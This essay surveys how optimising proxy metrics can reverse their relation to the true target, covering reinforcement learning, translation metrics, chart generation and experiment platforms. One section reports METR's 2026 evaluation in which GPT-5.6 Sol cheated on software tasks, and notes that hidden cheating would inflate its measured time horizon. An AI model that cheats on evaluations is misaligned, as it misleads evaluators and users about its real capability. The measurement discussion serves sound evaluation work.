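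El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown before. The metric underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting with the highest metric scored 986. They do not regard this simple model as strong evidence about real platforms, but it shows that maximising a metric can give a poor result even when its correlation with the goal is 0.8.

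### How a limit on the options turns progress around

Decline can also happen without large errors, when the proxy points in a slightly wrong direction. This does no harm until some limit gets in the way. Suppose a walker wants to go north-east but has a compass that always points east. Each metre east brings the walker 0.71 metres further north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 60 degrees south of east. Each metre along the fence still takes the walker half a metre east, so the proxy, distance east, keeps rising, but it also sets the walker back 0.26 metres in the north-east direction.

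*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a region with flat sides, and a reward function is a direction in that region. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the region, the true reward rises at first. When training reaches a side, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The angle between the direction of training and the proxy direction grows with these turns, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

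The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random one, and they counted any fall, however small, so this figure does not estimate how often real training goes wrong.

### Does the target have to fall?

The general law doesn't imply that the deviation is harmful. Maximising a proxy is, almost by definition, not the best way to maximise something else, but that doesn't mean the other quantity gets worse. For any target V that falls below its proxy U, the quantity 2U - V exceeds U by the same amount. With the numbers used for the best of n answers, U is d and V is d - 0.25d², so 2U - V is d + 0.25d². For small d, U is an equally good proxy for both. At d = 4, V is back at zero and 2U - V has reached 8.

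Some targets grow faster than their proxies. If a government aims to raise total income but measures the logarithm of income, each equal increase in the measure requires a larger rise in income than the last. The claim that optimisation does harm therefore needs a premise about the particular target and proxy.

One explanation is that the metric's original correlation with the target may not hold among the extreme options that optimisation reaches, so the target should drift back towards its average. This explains why gains disappear, but not why the target would end up worse than it started.

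Optimising a proxy can harm its target when resources are limited and the proxy leaves out things the target depends on. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the target depends on several features, the proxy includes only some of them, and increasing any feature uses resources. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on that feature could have gone towards the proxy.

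Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and resources allow only combinations with 2^x + 2^y of at most 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is a fall from 6 for a society that began with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 for one that began with 2 of each, even though both lose all their beauty.

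The two societies differ in whether they meet a condition Neth calls Actual Balance. The condition holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually does harm. Both societies meet a weaker condition, Minimal Balance, which requires only that the best attainable state does not have all the omitted features at their minimum. Minimal Balance guarantees that maximising the proxy falls short of the best result, but not that it does harm.

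Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had used a different condition, which Neth rejects because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and because it excludes any target that has a worst possible value. A survival rate is such a target, since it cannot go below zero, but optimising a bad proxy can still lower it.

Neth's conditions determine whether the final result is better or worse, but not when the decline begins. They also assume that someone will push the proxy to its maximum, which many organisations never come close to doing.

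### Where to stop

If the target rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence from the starting model worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score the model could reach at a given divergence.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping method that provably avoids the fall in true reward. The geometry suggests why this is possible. If we know that the true direction lies within θ degrees of the proxy, then a step at an angle φ to the proxy is at most θ + φ degrees from the true direction, and it cannot reduce the true reward if that sum is no more than 90. The walker's compass is 45 degrees off and the fence is 60 degrees from the compass direction, which adds up to 105, so the walker should stop at the fence. Since φ only grows during training, once the sum exceeds 90, no later step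 is guaranteed to be safe.

The rule may stop training too soon. If the true direction had been 45 degrees south of east, following the fence would have been right, but the rule would still have stopped the walker. A looser bound on θ makes the rule stop training earlier.

Neth suggests a simpler policy called "chill optimization", which is to stop as soon as the target starts to fall, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires knowing only whether the target is rising or falling. It works poorly when the target responds slowly. For example, an online platform that waits six months to see whether people are leaving does damage throughout that time.

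All of these rules require some information about the target, whether a bound on an angle, a correlation or a direction of change. The proxy alone cannot provide it, because the proxy's score rises both before and after the target peaks.

### Translations chosen by a metric

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that optimising one metric and evaluating with another can fail as a safeguard when the two metrics are related. They call this problem metric interference.

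In one experiment, a model wrote 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text, and a metric helped choose among them. The metrics COMET and BLEURT are trained neural networks, while chrF and BLEU count the characters or words that a translation shares with a reference translation. Higher scores are better on all four.

| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
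| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each trained metric gives its highest score when it is also used to choose the translations, and every other score in those two rows falls. chrF and BLEU can fall without the translations getting worse, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people generally preferred translations chosen this way, so COMET seems to exaggerate a real improvement here.

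The exaggeration is clearer in the scores of individual texts. When the researchers compared two models that had not used a metric to choose translations, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of texts. When a model had used COMET to choose, about a third of texts had a higher COMET score but a lower chrF score. Texts whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost 2 points on COMET. Normally, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. COMET scores were similarly distorted relative to human ratings.

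Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly. The two trained metrics correlate at 0.75 on individual texts, probably because developers built them in similar ways from similar data. If they share a mistake, a translation chosen because of that mistake will score too high on both, so COMET is no longer an independent check.

The effect was weaker when a metric only selected the training data. Models trained on 80,000 examples chosen by a metric scored higher than a model trained on random examples, both on that metric and on most others. One likely reason is that the metric was not used to select the finished model's translations.

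Pombal and colleagues propose correcting the inflated score by predicting it from many other metrics. The prediction is based on how that metric relates to the others in systems that no metric has influenced. On a standard test set, the corrected scores ranked translations and systems better than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction's inputs are still slightly biased because the other metrics share some of the distortion.

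### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

The adversarial variant, which the models of 2022 were not capable of, may now affect tests of what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

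The result depends on how METR scores those attempts, as R&D World reports.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

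The best way to score cheating attempts depends on what the metric is meant to measure. For a customer who wants to know which tasks the model will complete as instructed, a cheating attempt is a failure, and 11.3 hours may be a reasonable figure. If the aim is to measure capability, counting cheating as failure can make a strong model that often cheats look weaker than a less able one that never does. Counting it as success can overstate a model's capability by giving it credit for tasks it could not have completed without exploiting loopholes. Nobody knows how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done without cheating, so the three figures do not show that any ranking is reversed.

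The two lower figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating. An undetected cheating attempt would count as an ordinary success, so under either of those rules a model that hid its cheating better would get a longer time horizon.

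## Testing a metric's direction and repairing it

Testing whether a metric moves in the same direction as its target requires evidence about the target. The most direct evidence is a set of reference labels for the units the metric will rank. If the metric will rank language models, the units are models, so a thousand rated answers from five models are only five units. If it will be used to decide which website changes to launch, the units are experiments.

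### How many units a test needs

The weaker the correlation, the more units it takes to establish its sign. The usual calculation relies on Fisher's z transformation, which *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* describes. It turns a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)),

which roughly follows a bell curve with variance 1/(N - 3) in samples of N units. An 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires the true z to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

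N = 3 + (2.8/z)².

For a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3, the absolute value of z is 0.31 and N is about 85. A hearing study, *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, also gives 85 units for a correlation of 0.3, with 47 for 0.4 and 30 for 0.5. The smallest correlation that a study can reliably detect is 0.60 with 19 units, the number of models in RefusalBench, and 0.73 with 12 units.

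A correlation of -0.3 is large enough to matter. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the metric orders about 40% of pairs correctly, which is close to the 38% that two summarisation metrics ordered correctly among the most faithful systems. A study of 16 or 19 systems would usually fail to detect a reversal of that size.

Even a sample of 85 units establishes little more than the sign of the correlation. If the observed correlation is -0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.48 to -0.09. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a reversal, because that requires the whole interval to lie above zero.

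The formula also assumes accurate labels and equally informative units. Random error in the labels shrinks the observed correlation to the true correlation times the square root of the labels' reliability. At the reliability of 0.104 found at Zalando, an error-free proxy with a true correlation of -0.9 would show a correlation of only about -0.29. Provenzano also calculated that, for the median proxy, the 262 experiments there were equivalent to only about ten experiments that contributed equally, because a few with unusually large effects dominated the results.

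### Damaging outputs on purpose

A corruption test makes outputs worse in a known way and checks whether the score falls. It needs no ratings, as long as people agree that the change does damage.

*ChartGenEval* (Lin, 2026) applied such tests to charts for a rhythm game, which are the sequences of notes that a player has to hit in time with a song. Perplexity, a familiar metric for generated charts, measures how badly a language model predicts a sequence, and developers usually read a lower value as better. Lin replaced the note patterns in human-written charts for 40 songs with more common ones. Average perplexity fell by 37%, from 9.44 to 5.98, so a developer who trusted it would have picked the more monotonous charts. A language model had chosen the replacements, so they might have suited that model in particular, but perplexity also fell by 36% under a separately fitted model.

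Lin found a second reversal by filling each chart with repeats of its most common four-note pattern. This raised self-similarity, which some researchers use as a sign of musical structure, by 62%.

The full procedure applies each kind of damage at three strengths and requires the score to get worse as the damage increases. The score must also stay the same under harmless changes, such as moving the notes and the beat together by one second. Without that requirement, a score that gets worse after any change would pass. Seven measures passed on 80 further songs. The evidence against perplexity and self-similarity comes only from the 40 songs that Lin used to design the tests.

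Some metrics respond little or not at all to damage. Moving every note 60 milliseconds late puts a chart out of time with its song but leaves the gaps between notes unchanged, so measures based on those gaps hardly changed. Nam and colleagues measured both the metrics and their target, the accuracy of a detector trained on synthetic images. They kept the images fixed but deleted the labels for the rarer kinds of object, leaving 10 kinds out of 80. The detector's accuracy fell from 0.325 to 0.031, but four common distance measures did not change because they compare only the pixels.

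*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric's sensitivity as the share of outputs whose score falls after a language model has made them worse. Sensitivity alone cannot identify a reversal, because it would be zero both for a metric that never changes and for one that always rises. A tester also has to count how often the score rises.

Passing a corruption test doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of real systems. In the surgeon example, survival would pass because more patients die when operations are less skilful, yet it ranks the surgeons almost backwards. In the covariance condition, damaging the outputs tests the sign of *a* but not cov(D, Y). Conversely, perplexity might rank existing chart generators correctly if none of them overuses common patterns.

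### Similar units and new populations

Testers should therefore repeat the comparison with reference labels among similar units, such as surgeons whose patients are equally ill. If the sign of the relation changes within these groups, the factor that defines the groups explains at least part of the overall relation. Testers should not group by a mediator if they want to measure the whole effect.

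Testing four groups separately would take 85 units in each. If the relation is probably the same in all four, one can instead subtract each group's averages from the metric and the labels and calculate a single correlation, which takes only about 88 units in total.

A correlation can also change sign on a new kind of task. Ryan and colleagues tested a method that combines existing metrics by fitting a regression to human ratings. Its rank correlation with ratings of other items was 0.13 for simplified sentences and 0.20 for chatbot replies, but -0.21 for product descriptions and -0.12 for travel plans. Their collection included metrics designed for the first two tasks but none designed for the other two.

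Chance may explain part of the negative results, particularly for travel plans. The two datasets that produced them contain only 100 and 72 items, and the published margins of error reflect differences between repeated runs, not the choice of items. But the results show that fitting a metric to human ratings does not guarantee that it will correlate positively with new ones.

### Getting information out of a reversed metric

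A metric with a strong negative correlation can be more useful than one with a weak positive correlation. Suppose a company wants to know the average quality of its chatbot's answers. It has reference labels Y for n random answers, and a cheap score M for those answers and for N others. It can estimate average quality as

mean(Y) + k [mean of M over N - mean of M over n].

Suppose people rate 100 answers on a ten-point scale, and the ratings have an average of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is the number of tokens, which has a standard deviation of 200 and a correlation of -0.6 with the ratings. The rated answers average 520 tokens, while 10,000 unrated ones average 500. The best k is about -0.6 × 2/200 = -0.006 points per token. Because the rated answers are slightly longer than usual, they are probably slightly worse than usual, so the estimate rises to 6.0 + (-0.006) × (500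 - 520) = 6.12.

For any fixed k, this estimate is correct on average however bad the metric is. Both groups of answers are random samples from the same population, so the term in brackets averages zero. What k affects is the variance. With the best k, the variance is that of the labels alone multiplied by

1 - r² N/(N + n),

where r is the correlation between score and label. At r = -0.6 and with N much larger than n, the variance falls to 64%, so 100 labels do the work of about 156. If the company had only 100 unrated answers, they would do the work of 122. Because r is squared, a score with a correlation of -0.6 saves as many labels as one with +0.6. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses r² in the same way to plan how many labels a study needs.

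Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six translation datasets by estimating the difference in quality between two systems. The 95% confidence intervals based on a language model's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the same scores with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from the human labels alone.

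These savings shrink with few labels because analysts have to estimate k from the same data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, the correlation must exceed a minimum before the proxy scores help. When N is very large, that minimum is 1/√(n - 2) for n labels, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. At a correlation of zero, adding the scores makes the estimate worse. Gao, Sicilia and Shi also found that a standard significance test can give too many false positives in small samples, and they offer a permutation test as an alternative.

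### When flipping the sign is safe

Flipping a metric's sign is a cruder way to use it, since it uses no new labels and assumes the old relation still holds. Suppose a metric's correlation with the target averages -0.3 across populations, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In about one population in six, the correlation is positive, so the flipped metric moves opposite to the target. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this would happen in fewer than one in 700.

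Flipping the sign of FactCC, a summarisation metric, would help among the most faithful systems, but across all 16 systems it would lower the metric's pairwise accuracy from 79% to 21%. The sign-flipped token count also failed when GPT-OSS-120B ran at low effort. A combined estimate avoids this problem because k comes from current labels and changes sign when the relation does.

It also helps to have a reason to expect a negative correlation. Ryan and colleagues discard a metric that a language model wrote for a task if it correlates negatively with the ratings, because it was meant only to rise with quality. They keep existing metrics with negative correlations because length, for example, can reasonably fall as conciseness improves.

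### Repairs that remove the cause

If the cause of a reversal is known, removing that cause is better than flipping the metric's sign. Equalizing detection effort does this for event counts. Other metrics reverse because people read more as better when the quantity has a best range. For example, too much repetition makes a chart dull, but having none may make it feel shapeless.

Lin's remedy is to give full marks to any chart within the middle 80% of human charts of the same difficulty. Outside that range the score is

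1/(1 + d²),

where d is the distance from the range, measured in units of half its width. If human charts repeat between 20% and 60% of their patterns, half the width is 20 points. A chart with 80% repetition and one with no repetition then both have d = 1 and a score of 0.5. This score fell when Lin filled charts with a single pattern. The same treatment did not rescue perplexity, though, because even the strongest rewriting left the transformed score almost unchanged. An unusual chart can also be a good one, so a low score is only a reason to look more closely.

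Nam and colleagues tried to repair distances between image sets by comparing like with like. A global distance can mistake a difference in what the images contain for a difference in how realistic they look. Their method, Conditional-Composition Domain Match (CCDM), has four steps:

1. Sort the real and synthetic images into groups by the number of objects in each image and the objects' size.
2. Measure the distance between real and synthetic images within each group that has at least four of each.
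3. Average these distances, giving more weight to groups that are common among the real images.
4. Add a penalty if the two sets have different shares of images in each group.

A finer version also sorts the images by the most common kind of object in each. The table shows the three distances that had ranked training sets backwards and FID, a widely used distance that had ranked them well. Each entry is the rank correlation with detector accuracy, and a positive value means the distance tends to rank training sets in the right direction. CLIP and DINO are the vision models that supply the image features.

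| Distance | Images | Original | Grouped | Finely grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein, CLIP | Drone | -0.48 | +0.17 | +0.29 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, DINO | Drone | -0.38 | -0.39 | -0.42 |
| Wasserstein, DINO | Everyday | -0.39 | -0.41 | -0.17 |
| FID | Everyday | +0.91 | +0.80 | +0.01 |

Only one of the three reversed distances became positive, and with 19 training sets even +0.29 is too small to distinguish from zero. A likely reason is that the synthetic sets in each collection all followed the same layouts, so they barely differed in composition. Composition therefore could not have caused these reversals, so removing its influence would not be expected to correct them.

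The repair worked better where composition did vary. Nam and colleagues drew 15 sets of real photographs that differed in the number, size or kind of objects. Across these sets, the repair raised the average correlation for the two Gromov-Wasserstein distances from -0.21 to +0.38.

Across all 16 distances, they report average gains of 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the image collection. These figures are too high because, for each distance, they use whichever of the two groupings gave the higher correlation. With the same grouping for every distance, the average gain on everyday images works out to about 0.03 instead of the reported 0.11. On drone images it is 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the grouping, instead of 0.06.

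Grouping also leaves less data for each comparison. FID requires estimating a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix, but the fine groups contained a median of 16 images. This probably explains why FID's correlation fell from +0.91 to almost zero. Distances that need fewer images for a stable value mostly improved.

### Identical scores, opposite targets

Even unlimited proxy data cannot establish a metric's direction without some evidence about the target. Suppose four clinics count patients' complaints, and each complaint reports a real error. The table gives two possible explanations of the same counts, with all rates per 1,000 patients.

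| Clinic | Complaints | Errors, explanation 1 | Share reported | Errors, explanation 2 | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 50% | 100 | 10% |
| B | 20 | 40 | 50% | 80 | 25% |
| C | 30 | 60 | 50% | 60 | 50% |
| D | 40 | 80 | 50% | 50 | 80% |

Complaints rank the clinics correctly under the first explanation, which makes clinic A the safest, and in reverse order under the second, which makes it the most dangerous. Both explanations produce the same complaints, so we need outside evidence, such as an audit of patients' records, to tell which is right.

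Labels from another population help only if something about the relation between the metric and the quantity it measures also holds in the new population. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It shows that no method can always estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about how the new population differs from the old one.

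Adding more proxies doesn't remove the ambiguity about direction. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, show how to estimate several classifiers' accuracies from their predictions alone, assuming that the classifiers make errors independently. Under that assumption, two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases, because both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. Two classifiers that are each right only 20% of the time also agree in 68% of cases. Determining the direction therefore requires a further assumption, such as that most classifiers do better than chance.

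### Corrections that make a ranking worse

A correction that is exactly right on average can still do harm. Provenzano studied how a platform should use its past experiments to choose among candidate proxies. A natural method is to rank the candidates by the covariance between their treatment effects and the target's. Sampling errors shared by the proxy and the target also contribute to this covariance, but statisticians can estimate that contribution accurately and subtract it.

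In Provenzano's example, candidate A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target and candidate B has 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the gap between them is 0.8 before the correction and 0.2 after it. The uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same, so it is four times as large relative to the gap. The platform would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank the two candidates as reliably as before.

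Provenzano then simulated an archive like Zalando's, with 262 experiments and a very noisy target, and gave each correction the exact size of the shared error.

| Correction | Pairs of proxies in the right order |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Adjust for error in the proxy, keep the shared error | 85.4% |
| Remove the shared error | 64.3% |
| Remove the shared error and convert to a correlation | 42.1% |

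The drop of 40 points in the last row partly reflects missing scores. The conversion requires an estimate of how much the true effects on the target vary. When that estimate is negative or too close to zero, the proxy has no usable score, and Provenzano counts any pair that includes it as wrong. In another run of the simulation, the method correctly ordered 67.6% of the pairs in which both proxies had scores, still about 14 points below the uncorrected method.

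Keeping the shared error helped because, at Zalando, proxies that correlate with the target across customers also tend to have matching treatment effects. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60.2%, slightly below the 63.2% of the method that removes the error. On a platform with a lot of clickbait, the shared error would make the wrong proxies look better, so removing it could help.

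With unlimited experiments, removing the shared error would rank every pair correctly, while the uncorrected method would rank 90.9% correctly. But at Zalando's level of noise, the correction still ranked fewer pairs correctly than the uncorrected method with 1,000 experiments. On held-out real experiments, the methods performed in nearly the order the simulation predicted, although no single difference between a correction and the uncorrected method was statistically significant. Length adjustment carries a similar risk.

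### Testing again after training

Training a system on a repaired metric can change the system's outputs, so earlier tests of the metric may no longer apply. One of Lin's measures, the share of a chart's notes that fall on the beat, passed its corruption test, but a generator could raise it by deleting every note that is off the beat. Lin therefore reads it together with the number of notes. Lin also takes the beat from the song's official chart, so a generator cannot improve its score by declaring a different beat. A model trained to raise Youden's J on a fixed set of prompts might learn to recognise those prompts without getting better at judging new ones.

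Corruption tests can reveal some of these loopholes before training starts, and Lin recommends testing any candidate reward against the failure it is meant to prevent. These tests cannot reveal loopholes that nobody has thought of. To find those, developers need new reference labels for a random sample of the trained system's outputs. With a sample of 100, they can detect a correlation of about 0.28 between metric and label, which is enough to notice if a strong relation has changed sign.

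The same labels show whether training has improved the outputs. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 labels before training and 100 after it can reliably detect a change of about 0.8 points in average quality. If the metric has risen and the average rating has fallen by that much, optimisation has reversed the metric's direction. Detecting a slower decline would take more labels, and without them it could go unnoticed over several rounds of training.
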